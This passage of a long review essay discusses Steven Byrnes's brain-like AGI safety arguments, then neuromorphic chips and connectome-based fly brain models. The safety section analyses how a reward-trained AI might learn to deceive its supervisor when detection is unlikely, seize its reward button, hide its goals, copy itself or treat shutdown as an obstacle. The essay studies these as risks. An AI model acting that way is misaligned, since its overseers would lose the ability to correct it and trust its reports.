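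Neuroscientists remain divided. Byrnes thinks Randall O'Reilly, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human psychology and AI safety, probably agrees with him, as do Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build brain-inspired AI. He expects that the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and Joshua Tenenbaum probably disagree. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his "remarkable synthesis", but its writer was already sympathetic, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. The rewiring experiments make it more likely than not that the sensory cortex uses a broadly general learning method. They are much weaker evidence about the regions people use for language and planning, where such experiments are impossible.

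### Filling in the reward function

Hawkins agrees with Byrnes about the two subsystems but not about the danger. He argues that the cortex on its own has no goals and is about as threatening as a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to stop at a cortex. A useful machine also needs something to steer it, and its makers would have to design that part. Their code would contain what he calls a "reward function slot", which they could fill with anything. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint of the series, he warns that the wrong choice would make the system "callously indifferent to human welfare".

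He expects makers to include curiosity, because the system won't learn without it, and to leave out compassion and guilt, which it doesn't need in order to learn. They would probably also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase the balance of a bank account. That drive would work at first, because a weak system can only raise the balance in ways its makers thought of. A more capable one could borrow money or hack the bank's website.

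Rewarding human approval looks safer. Suppose a brain-like AI writes software, and a supervisor presses a button to reward work she approves of. The supervisor can judge only what she sees. Say that work which looks successful earns 1, an honest admission of failure earns 0.2, and getting caught hiding a failure costs 5. If p is the chance of getting caught, hiding a failure earns on average

(1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

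With p at 20%, this comes to −0.2, so honesty earns more reward. With p at 10%, it comes to 0.4, and hiding the failure earns more. The two are equal when p is about 13%. The supervisor would therefore see a clumsy system become honest, but the same reward would teach a more skilful one to deceive her. A still more capable system might take control of the button.

That is a badly chosen reward, but the system could also learn a bad goal from a well-chosen one. Suppose a supervisor makes no mistakes and rewards the system only when its software works, but each time she is also smiling and the report is short. Learning raises the value of whatever thoughts came before the reward, so the system could come to value working software, smiles, short reports or some mixture of them. It would behave the same way in training whichever it valued, and the difference would appear only later, for example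 when a long report was needed to explain a serious fault. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Goal misgeneralisation can also be helpful. A system that had come to value good work for its own sake would not want to seize the button, like the person who refuses the bliss implant that Herd and colleagues imagined. If the system learned to predict reward more accurately, it might lose this protection. So engineers can't simply choose a reward and make the system pursue it as faithfully as possible.

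Byrnes has slightly reworded the alignment problem. In the original version, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, he described it as making an AI try to do something its designers intended. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he asks instead whether the AI's motivations are what the designers had in mind. He doesn't specify in either version what the designers should have in mind, which he regards as an open question.

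Engineers who work on reinforcement learning routinely deal with bad rewards. They train a system, switch it off if they don't like what it does, change something and try again. In a passage added in January 2026, Byrnes argues that this approach will keep working, and keep producing impressive products, until a system can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. It might then hide its goals or copy itself elsewhere, so a long run of successful corrections would be weak evidence that the next one will work.

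He also argues that a good upbringing would help little. Because a brain-like AI would keep learning after its release, he thinks its habits would eventually depend on its reward function and the real world rather than on its early training. This contradicts Jilk and colleagues, who wanted to raise such a machine among people who treated it well. Twin studies give Byrnes some support, since the home that children share has surprisingly little effect on their adult personalities. But those studies mostly compare ordinary homes. Romanian children who spent more than six months in the orphanages of the 1980s often had lasting difficulties, even after years with adoptive families. Upbringing may matter most when it is very bad, and nobody knows what would count as very bad for a machine.

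### Controlled AI and AI with social instincts

Byrnes distinguishes two main strategies, which he also discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*. One is to build "controlled" AI, which wants to do whatever its supervisor wants, or wants only to finish one limited task, such as designing a better solar cell. The other is to give AI something like human social instincts, so that it cares about people for its own reasons.

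A controlled AI would do better on several components of controllability, since it would accept new goals, corrections and a shutdown. But no one knows how to write a reward function for "do what my supervisor wants". That is an abstract concept, which would exist only as an unlabeled part of the machine's learned model of the world. In 2023 Byrnes sketched a workaround in which engineers would let the system learn about the world, find the internal pattern that is active when it thinks about human flourishing, and directly assign that pattern a high value. He called the plan "mediocre". The pattern might not mean quite what the engineers thought, and its meaning could shift as the system kept learning.

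Control also conflicts with usefulness. An AI that has preferences about the world months or years from now has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its other goals. Makers could try to remove all these long-range preferences, but Byrnes expects that the resulting AI would achieve little and lose out to a competitor's less cautious system. People combine long-range preferences with other kinds, such as wanting to keep a promise, and still get a lot done. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could have a similar mixture, but he doesn't know how to produce it.

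In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues for social instincts on the grounds that we already rely on them. If people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably are too, and if people aren't, the outlook is bad anyway. This is a fair reason to begin with human drives, but it leaves open how human-like the AIs must be. Makers would presumably want to leave out jealousy and status-seeking, and nobody knows whether compassion would work normally without them. A machine with human-like feelings might also be able to suffer, and switching it off could be seriously wrong.

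Byrnes calls rewards like the approval button "behaviourist" because they depend only on what someone can observe from outside, so they teach a system not to get caught. A social drive can also respond to thoughts. People can feel guilty about things that nobody will ever discover, and even about things they have only thought of doing. A reward function that responded to a machine's thoughts in this way might discourage it from planning a deception. Engineers would probably have to know how the brain does this to write such a function.

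Experiments in mice support Byrnes's claim that kind and unkind behaviour both start in the steering subsystem. In 2011 Lin and colleagues used light to activate a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found hypothalamic cells that promote parenting. When they activated these cells in males that would normally attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead. A comparison with MuZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, also supports the claim. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would never begin to pursue justice.

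But a sense of justice is far more complex than grooming pups. Byrnes guesses that when people think about a friend in pain, their learned predictors produce a faint version of their own response to pain, and an innate circuit detects that this response reflects someone else's pain. No one has found that circuit. Even in rodents, confident accounts can be wrong. For decades, researchers thought prairie voles needed the receptor for the hormone oxytocin to form lasting pairs, but in 2023 Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without it, and the animals paired up normally. The human hypothalamus is about the size of an almond and lies deep in the head, where scanners can barely distinguish its parts. This lack of detail is one reason Byrnes supports mapping connectomes.

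So neither strategy is ready. He observes that reinforcement learning researchers, who could work on them, have put far more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. The revised series adds "reward function design" to his list of recommended research programmes, with a rating of four stars out of five, or five for work aimed directly at safety.

### What if language models get there first?

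All this would matter much less if language models reached human-level ability soon. Byrnes wrote in 2024 that if AI of today's general type were five years from human-level ability, there would almost certainly be no need to think about brain-like AI, though he thought that was a very big "if".

His main reply is that answering hard exam questions is a poor test. He proposes testing whether an AI can, without human help, found a company and build it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. In January 2026 he judged that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He attributes the failure to how they learn. Their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human-written text, which in his view makes them fairly easy to direct but unable to work things out far beyond what people already know. He also argues that the good behaviour of today's chatbots is little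 evidence of how a brain-like AI would behave, since it would learn mostly by pursuing rewards rather than by imitation.

Byrnes's warning about chatbots is persuasive, but his prediction that language models will stall is less so. They have been taking on longer and longer tasks, so any list of their failures goes out of date within months. Companies also increasingly train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The more of their ability comes from this training, the less reason Byrnes has to expect them to stall and the more reason he has to worry about what goals they will learn. He thinks they can't learn an unfamiliar subject on the fly, but this is hard to test because, as he concedes, a model that passes may have been trained on the subject.

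Byrnes's definition makes his forecast even harder to judge. He counts an AI as brain-like if it uses the same key methods as the brain, whether its makers copied or reinvented them, and he thinks it much more likely than not that someone will eventually build one. A company that gradually added lifelong learning and long-range planning to its language models might therefore prove him right without drawing on neuroscience.

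## From 2021 to 2026: larger chips and language models on them

Byrnes expects brain-like algorithms to run on ordinary chips. Since 2021, the makers of neuromorphic chips have mostly done the reverse by adapting their chips to run ordinary algorithms, including language models. Some of the new machines save energy, but spikes contribute less to the savings than the word "neuromorphic" suggests.

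### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's second Loihi chip, released to researchers in 2021, fits up to a million neurons into half the area of the first, which had 128,000. It holds slightly fewer synapses, 120 million compared with 128 million. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes the larger changes, which make the chip more flexible. Users can now write a short program for each neuron, whereas the first Loihi offered only versions of the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The learning rules can use a signal meant for one neuron, such as its share of the error, so the chip can approximate backpropagation. A spike can also carry a number, usually of 8 bits.

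That last change removes a problem with converted networks, which need about 256 time steps to express an 8-bit number as a firing rate. A Loihi 2 neuron can send the number in one message and then send nothing until its value changes. Suppose a neuron's output over five video frames is 50, 50, 51, 51 and 80, and it reports only changes of at least 5. It sends 50, then nothing for three frames, then +30. It sends two messages instead of five, and the receiver's value is never off by more than 1. Intel estimated from simulations that networks of this kind would be over ten times faster and more energy-efficient than the rate-coded networks on the first chip.

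Loihi 2 can also store one convolutional filter and apply it across an entire image. Like the previous feature, this weight sharing makes the chip more useful but less like a brain, since nobody has found it in the cortex.

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory whose researchers want to try brain-based computing on a large scale, according to the laboratory's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*.

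Intel claimed that Hala Point could perform 20 quadrillion operations a second on conventional deep networks, and 15 trillion a second per watt. According to the small print, engineers tested it on a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each, removed nine-tenths of the connections, and fed it random noise. With about a tenth of the neurons active at a time, only about one multiplication in a hundred remained. Intel also says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses a second, about a fiftieth of 20 quadrillion, so the larger figure presumably counts the operations that the machine skipped.

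Skipping needless work is a real saving, but this network had no task, so nobody could check whether it still worked after losing nine-tenths of its connections. A table by Katti and colleagues lists the same 15 trillion beside 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100. The H100's figure is also favorable, since it is based on half the weights being zero.

### SpiNNaker2 and the Darwin chips

SpiNNaker2, which the Dresden University of Technology developed with the Manchester group, still runs neurons as software on small ARM cores, now 152 to a chip. Each core has extra circuits for the matrix multiplication that conventional networks use, and each chip has 2 gigabytes of ordinary memory beside it. Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *SpiNNaker2* that over 35,000 chips have been manufactured for a machine with about 5 million cores. The design allows for twice as many cores, according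 to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024).

Gonzalez and colleagues report tests on a much smaller scale than the full machine. One chip recognised hand gestures with less energy per time step than two Nvidia GPUs when each device handled one input at a time. Larger batches did not reduce SpiNNaker2's energy use per input, so they favour the GPU. In another test, a network learned 12 spoken commands with a rule called e-prop, which uses only information available at the time. The network reached 91% accuracy, and e-prop needed 20% less memory than backpropagation.

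The most brain-like of these experiments ran on a prototype. The network kept only 1.3% of its possible connections, and during training it repeatedly dropped weak ones and tried new ones at random. It learned to read handwritten digits in 64 kilobytes of memory, taking as long as a desktop processor but using about a hundredth of the energy. Its error rate was 3.4%, the same as Le Cun and colleagues' network had on a different set of digits almost thirty years earlier. So brain-like learning works on these chips, but on problems that stopped being hard long ago.

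Zhejiang University in China has concentrated on the connections between chips. Sending a message across a circuit board from one packaged chip to another is far slower, and uses far more energy, than sending it within a chip. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers mounted 64 of the university's Darwin3 chips on a single disc of silicon 30 centimetres across to avoid sending messages across a circuit board. The system has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses, and uses about 100 watts.

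Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation. They also report a peak of 64 trillion operations a second, which would take 314 watts at 4.9 picojoules each. A power budget of 100 watts would allow about 20 trillion operations a second, so the peak and the measured energy can't describe the same run.

The wafer also ran a network based on a zebrafish's brain, with 70,000 neurons, and one based on a mouse's, with 9.5 million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a real mouse brain. The wiring of the simulations correlated with the biological wiring at 0.90 for the fish and 0.65 for the mouse. These correlations measure how well the wiring was preserved on the chip, not whether the simulated mouse brain could produce behavior such as navigation. Other researchers have run a model of the fruit fly's brain on Loihi 2.

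| System | Neurons and synapses | Power | Peak claim | What its makers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Up to 1 million and 120 million per chip | About 17 watts for a 24-chip language model | Up to 10 times faster than Loihi | 41.5 tokens a second from a small language model |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion and 128 billion | At most 2,600 watts | 20 quadrillion operations a second | Efficiency on a pruned network fed random noise |
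| SpiNNaker2 | Depends on the software | About 0.7 watts per chip | 6.4 trillion operations a second per watt | Gestures, spoken commands and digits on single chips |
| DarwinWafer | 150 million and 6.4 billion | About 100 watts | 64 trillion synaptic operations a second | 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation; fish and mouse networks |
| NorthPole | No spiking neurons; 224 megabytes of memory per chip | Under 55 watts per card | 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second per rack | 2.8 milliseconds per token from a mid-sized language model, at 10 kilowatts |

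### How far Hala Point is from a brain

The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so matching that number would take 10¹⁴ / (1.28 × 10¹¹) ≈ 780 Hala Points. They would use 780 × 2.6 kilowatts, or about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Wafers from Zhejiang would use slightly less, about 1.6 megawatts.

Both are worse than the 400 kilowatts implied by Modha's plan for a rack of TrueNorth chips, but TrueNorth's synapses were much cruder and it ran no faster than a brain. Intel says a full Hala Point can run 20 times faster than a brain. At that speed, 780 of them would use about 100 kilojoules for each second of brain activity simulated, while a brain uses 20 joules. That reduces the gap to a factor of 5,000. But the extra speed can't reduce the number of machines, because every synapse still needs its own place in memory.

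Hala Point also has too few synapses per neuron, about 110 compared with over 1,000 in the brain. The 780 Hala Points needed to match the brain's synapse count would therefore have ten times as many neurons as a person. Synapses are stored in memory, which takes up most of the space on these chips, so space limits the number of synapses more than the number of neurons.

A system's abilities depend on which connections it has and what it has learned, and a larger chip does not provide either. Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to an owl's, but a similar count does not give the machine similar abilities. A synapse count measures how many numbers a machine can hold, and five large hard disks can hold 10¹⁴ one-byte numbers without being intelligent. The network that Intel tested with random noise had billions of connections but could not perform any task. Neuron counts are a poor guide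 even among animals, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Transformers fit Loihi 2 badly. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer looks back at stored records of all the earlier ones, and this store grows with the text. In Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, researchers used an existing model with 370 million parameters that avoids the problem. Its weights can only be −c, 0 or c, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input where another model would multiply. In place of attention it has a memory h of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

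hₜ = fₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)cₜ

Here cₜ is the new information and fₜ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old memory to keep. If fₜ stays at 0.9, about 35% of the old content is left after ten tokens. A leaky neuron loses its charge in much the same way, and each neuron on the chip can hold one element of h in its local memory.

The team then had to remove the operations that Loihi 2 can't perform. They converted the model's weights to 8-bit integers and its signals to 16-bit ones, and replaced a curve and a square root with short lookup tables and approximations. In tests on a GPU that imitated this arithmetic, the model lost no accuracy, but its accuracy was already low. It averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 33%, while Qwen2, a conventional model only about a third larger, averaged 51.1%.

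Finally, they put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate chip and measured how fast it could write for a single user:

| Hardware and model | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 41.5 | 0.4 joules |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, transformer with 400 million parameters | 13 to 15 | 0.7 to 1.2 joules |
| Nvidia H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 13 | 10 joules |
| Nvidia H100, transformer with 370 million parameters | 21 to 23 | 5.5 to 8.2 joules |

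The Jetson, a small GPU for robots and cameras, is the fairer comparison. Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast and used about half the energy. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites another account of language models on Loihi 2, with up to four times the speed and as little as a tenth of the energy.

The comparison with the H100 looks more impressive but is less informative. At 16 bits per weight the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, and an H100 can read at least 2,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. It could fetch the whole model over 2,000 times a second, yet it produced only 13 tokens a second, so memory speed was not the limit. Software was probably keeping the processor waiting. The H100 was also serving only one user. If it had served 25 at once without using more power, it would have matched Loihi 2's energy per token. On long prompts, where a GPU can process many tokens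 together, the H100 read several times faster than Loihi 2 and, from about 4,000 tokens, was more efficient.

Some of Loihi 2's advantage comes from using 8-bit weights while the GPUs used 16-bit ones. Some comes from keeping the weights beside the processors, and a little from skipping the 35% of weights that are zero. None comes from all-or-nothing spikes, because the messages carried numbers. Loihi 2 also ran at the same speed however long the text was, but this was due to the model, which did the same on the H100.

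The full 24-chip system also used nearly seven times as much energy per token as Abreu and colleagues first estimated. They had calculated 0.059 joules from tests of a single block on one chip. When the model generates text, each block has to wait for the one before it, so only one chip works at a time while the others sit idle but still draw power. Messages between chips also slowed the system. Abreu and colleagues expect to close most of the gap, but they have not yet moved the model's first and last layers onto the chips, and the last layer alone needs seven more chips.

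### NorthPole keeps the memory and drops the spikes

Modha's group at IBM followed TrueNorth with NorthPole, which has no spiking neurons and cannot learn. NorthPole has 256 cores and keeps TrueNorth's layout, in which each core has its own memory. All the weights stay on the chip while a network runs, and only the inputs and outputs move on or off it.

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, used these chips to run Granite, an IBM language model with 8 billion parameters. They used two single-chip cards for each of the model's 40 layers and four for the output, 84 in total. The cards work like an assembly line. While one pair processes the first layer for one user, the next pair processes the second layer for another, so idle chips are much less of a problem than they were on Loihi 2. With 28 users, each got a new token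 every 2.8 milliseconds, and the system produced about 10,000 tokens a second.

The cards and their servers used 10 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token. That is two and a half times the energy per token that Loihi 2 used for a model less than a twentieth of the size. Three copies of the model would fill a rack and use 30 kilowatts, which DeBole and colleagues extrapolated from the 10 kilowatts they measured.

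Low precision was essential because 4-bit weights take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones. To recover the accuracy lost in compression, the team trained the compressed model for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs. It then averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original. NorthPole, like TrueNorth, therefore depends on GPUs to prepare its networks.

DeBole and colleagues give no comparison with a GPU. In a 2024 paper on a model with 3 billion parameters, the same group reported that its hardware produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as GPUs running at their fastest response time. GPUs are least efficient in that setting because they can't process many users' requests together. The advantage is real for people who need instant answers, but much smaller for a company whose customers can wait a fraction of a second.

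NorthPole's gains come from low precision and from placing memory beside the processor. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, so an 800-square-millimetre chip holds only 224 megabytes. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits in a single H100's 80 gigabytes. On NorthPole it would need 440 cards in two racks. At the same number of cards per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards.

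The users' text has to share the same space. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the maximum length from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000, they had to halve the number of users to 14. In both setups, the 84 cards have room for about 57,000 tokens in total, which one user could fill with a long book. IBM therefore aims NorthPole at companies with small, specialised models.

Fellous and colleagues also write that neuromorphic hardware must overcome the memory limit of a single chip before it can run today's large models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no current neuromorphic chip can run a model as large as those leading companies deploy. The largest spiking language models demonstrated so far are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. According to the paper, these chips could be used sooner to run small models on phones and other devices.

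### Computing in memory with memristors

Loihi 2 and NorthPole put memory next to the processor. In a grid of memristors, the memory also does the multiplication. Memristors might also fit more weights into the same area, since each one can be set to any of several levels of conductance, while a cell of ordinary on-chip memory holds one bit. Commercial memristors still mostly store one bit each.

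Katti and colleagues describe four families of such devices. Resistive memory grows and breaks a thin conducting filament. Magnetic memory flips the magnetisation of one layer relative to another, and ferroelectric memory flips the electrical polarisation of a film. Phase-change memory uses heat pulses to switch a glassy material between an ordered state that conducts well and a disordered one that conducts badly, or to leave it in between.

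IBM's HERMES chip, an analogue machine with 64 cores of phase-change memory, uses more energy per operation when it computes more precisely. It performs 9.76 trillion operations a second per watt in a quick, rough mode, but 2.48 trillion in a more precise mode that reads the grid four times. It also uses energy to convert numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers, which a digital chip doesn't have to do.

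Phase-change memory has a further fault. After it is set, the disordered material slowly relaxes and its conductance falls, roughly as

G(t) = G₀ (t/t₀)^(−ν)

With a typical ν of 0.05, the conductance drops by 11% each time the age of the stored value grows tenfold. A network whose weights all shrink like this gradually becomes less accurate, so engineers usually try to suppress the drift or correct for it.

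A team at Peking University put drift to use instead. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (*Science*, July 2026) describes a chip that combines controlled drift with multiplication inside the memory. The chip runs neural dynamical systems, in which a network calculates how fast something is changing and the machine uses that rate to update it in small steps. In the simplest version, each step moves a point from x to x + h·f(x), where f(x) is the network's output and h is the step size. A GPU is poorly suited to this because each step must wait for the one before it.

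The team used the chip to reconstruct the brain's folded surface. A program can do this by starting from a smooth surface and moving its points until they follow the folds in a scan. The chip completed one iteration in 2.12 milliseconds. It was 4 to 36 times faster than other specialised chips for such calculations and used 12 to 25 times less power. Peking University advertises a speed-up of up to 478 times over Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and TrendForce (2026) gives the full range as 50 to 478.

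That range applies only to this task, and the paper's abstract attributes it to "hardware measurements and simulations". It doesn't show how the chip would run a language model. Although the task produces a picture of a brain, the work is not a step towards brain-like AI. The chip copies the brain at the level of the device, by storing and computing in one place, but the algorithm it runs has little basis in biology.

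Another memristor chip, from the University of Hong Kong and Hewlett Packard Labs, works more like the brain in that it performs associative memory, recalling a whole pattern from part of it, as people do when a few notes bring back a song. In the classic model, the Hopfield network, N neurons can reliably store only about 0.14N random patterns, or 140 for a thousand neurons. HKU (2026) reports that its chip overcomes a long-standing limit on capacity and stays reliable when a large fraction of the hardware fails. If that tolerance extends to other kinds of network, it would matter more than the added capacity, because unreliable devices are the main reason memristors have stayed in the laboratory.

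### Why these chips remain a niche

In 2021 Intel named two obstacles to selling neuromorphic chips. The first was memory, since a larger network always needs more chips, which raises the price. The second was software. Programs written for GPUs don't work on neuromorphic chips, so each research group wrote its own tools and often duplicated others' work. Intel released an open set of tools called Lava. By 2024, according to Gonzalez and colleagues, a common format let users move spiking networks between seven simulators and four kinds of chip. In 2026 Katti and colleagues still counted immature software among the main obstacles.

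In their 2025 analysis of the road to market, Muir and Sheik judge digital chips with conventional memory to be closest to commercial use, and memristor grids furthest from it. They expect the first real markets to be in sensors, drones and robots. Speck, a chip that combines a camera with a spiking processor, illustrates why. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* reports that it typically needs between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts for vision tasks. A drone can't carry a GPU that uses thousands of times as much. Input from such a camera is also sparse, because its pixels report only changes, so spikes do save energy here.

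Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that GPUs won partly through luck. Conventional networks ran well on them, so companies invested in better GPUs, which made conventional networks more attractive. With the same investment, neuromorphic chips might have done as well. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test. But designers of conventional chips can adopt the most successful neuromorphic ideas without making the chips neuromorphic. The H100 already supports 8-bit arithmetic and can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, and its successors could keep more memory beside their processors. NorthPole has most of TrueNorth's advantages without its spikes. Learning on the chip from sparse signals, while the machine is in use, would be the hardest idea to adopt, but so far it has worked only on small problems.

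## From 2023 to 2026: wiring maps made into running models

Hala Point has room for over a billion neurons, but its users have to decide how to connect them. One option is to copy a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring. In 2024 researchers published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and several groups have turned it into running models. The results give a fair idea of how much an engineer can get from a brain's wiring alone.

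### How researchers map a brain

Researchers map brains much as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for uploading, by slicing dead tissue and photographing it with electron microscopes. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, because one wrong join can fuse two cells. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, cost $16,500 per finished neuron. It took 15 years and came out in 1986. In recent work on zebrafish larvae, the cost is roughly $100 per neuron.

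The images show where the synapses are but little of their chemistry. They don't show a synapse's receptors, which affect how strongly it acts, or the ion channels in a cell's membrane, which affect how easily the cell fires. Modellers usually assume that ten synapses between two cells act twice as strongly as five, and they use software to guess which transmitter each cell releases. Neuropeptides, a family of signalling chemicals, can act on cells far from any synapse, so tracing the wiring doesn't reveal which cells they affect. The images don't show the rules of plasticity either, because dead tissue preserves the synapses only as they were at one moment.

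The worm, with only about 300 neurons, shows how much this matters. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in its head while recording the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring implied, because some travelled outside the synapses. Almost forty years after the worm's connectome was published, the best worm models can crawl and respond to simple sensory signals, but none reproduces everything the worm does.

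### A fly brain with one free number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built about the simplest model that the fly's map allows. All 127,400 of its neurons are identical leaky integrate-and-fire units, which obey

20 dV/dt = g − V and 5 dg/dt = −g

Here V is the voltage above its resting level in millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and time is in milliseconds. When a neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275n in each neuron it connects to, where n is the number of synapses between the two. If the sender's transmitter is inhibitory, g falls by that amount instead. Solving the equations shows that a single spike raises V by at most 0.275n × 4^(−4/3), or about 0.043n. The threshold is 7 millivolts, so about 160 synapses have to act at almost the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 is the model's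 only free parameter. The other constants came from earlier studies of flies.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. This control rules out the possibility that any network with the same mix of strong and weak connections would produce the same response. But shuffling changes so much at once that it can't show which features of the wiring matter.

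They also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no such effect, 4 also made the fly extend it. The model was right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types had the effect. Its success in finding 10 of those 14 is more impressive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

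One prediction, about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, was new. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and experiments confirmed both effects.

The model's neurons stay silent until something excites them, so it can't represent a cell that works by quietening a neighbour that is already active. It also got a cell type called Usnea wrong, probably because Usnea uses neuropeptides.

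Nobody trained this model, so its successes come from the map, the guesses about transmitters and the borrowed constants. But those successes are in two reflexes, feeding and antenna cleaning, in which the signal takes a fairly short path from sense organ to motor output. The model also can't learn, because its connections never change.

### What training added to the fly's eye

Motion detection is harder to predict from wiring because it depends on timing. A motion detector has to compare the light reaching one point of the eye now with the light that reached the next point a moment ago, and a wiring map doesn't show delays.

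*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used training to fill this gap. Its network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1.5 million connections fixed by the map. That left 734 unknown numbers: how quickly each cell type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. The number is this small because the model repeats the same wiring behind each of 721 points of the eye, much as a convolutional network reuses its filters. This is a reasonable approximation because the fly's real columns of cells are very regular.

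The team trained the network with backpropagation to estimate motion in video clips, adding a small network to read out the answer. They used no recordings from flies in the training. They made 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 studies of real flies. Some cells in a fly's eye respond to brightening and others to darkening, and the models' typical prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors.

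By removing one ingredient at a time, Lappalainen and colleagues found out where these successes came from:

| What the model had | Prefers light or dark | Detects motion | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full map, trained | Good | Good | Good |
| Full map, random values for the 734 numbers | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Which cells connect and whether they excite or inhibit, trained without synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
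| Only which types of cell connect, trained | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The preference for light or dark therefore came from the wiring, while motion detection needed both the wiring and the training.

Training didn't always produce the fly's own solution. T4c cells in a real fly detect upward motion, but the 50 versions fell into three groups, in which T4c detected upward motion, downward motion or no particular direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, a spread of about 1%. Versions with the same map and training could therefore perform almost equally well even when an important cell detected the opposite direction. The correct group did have the lowest error, and across all 50 versions, better scores tended to go with more realistic motion detectors (a correlation of 0.60). A good score here is some evidence that a version works like the real fly, but not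 strong evidence.

### The fly's wiring on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) tested whether brain-like chips could hold the wiring of a real brain, which is much less regular than an artificial network's. They moved Shiu and colleagues' model onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, about 1% of the number in Hala Point. They did not train the model, so its behaviour still came from the wiring map.

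The fly model barely fit on the chips. One neuron in the fly receives connections from 10,356 others, too many for the small memory of a single core. Many of the connections to any one neuron have the same strength, so the team stored each strength once for all the connections that share it. This cut the most entries any neuron needed to 165. The method works only because the connections never change. If the model could learn, each synapse would need its own entry, and the model would need more chips or a cleverer method.

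A simulated second of the sugar experiment took 4.4 seconds in Brian 2, the standard program that Shiu and colleagues had used, and 0.054 seconds on Loihi 2. With coarser time steps it took 0.012 seconds, a speed-up of over 350 times. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active, and when Wang and colleagues made all of them fire 40 times a second, the speed-up fell to two to three times and the chips ran several times slower than a real fly's brain. These comparisons are with programs on ordinary processors, so a GPU might have narrowed the gap.

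### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of over 125,000 neurons connected to a simulated body. Futurism quotes a co-founder who wrote of "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

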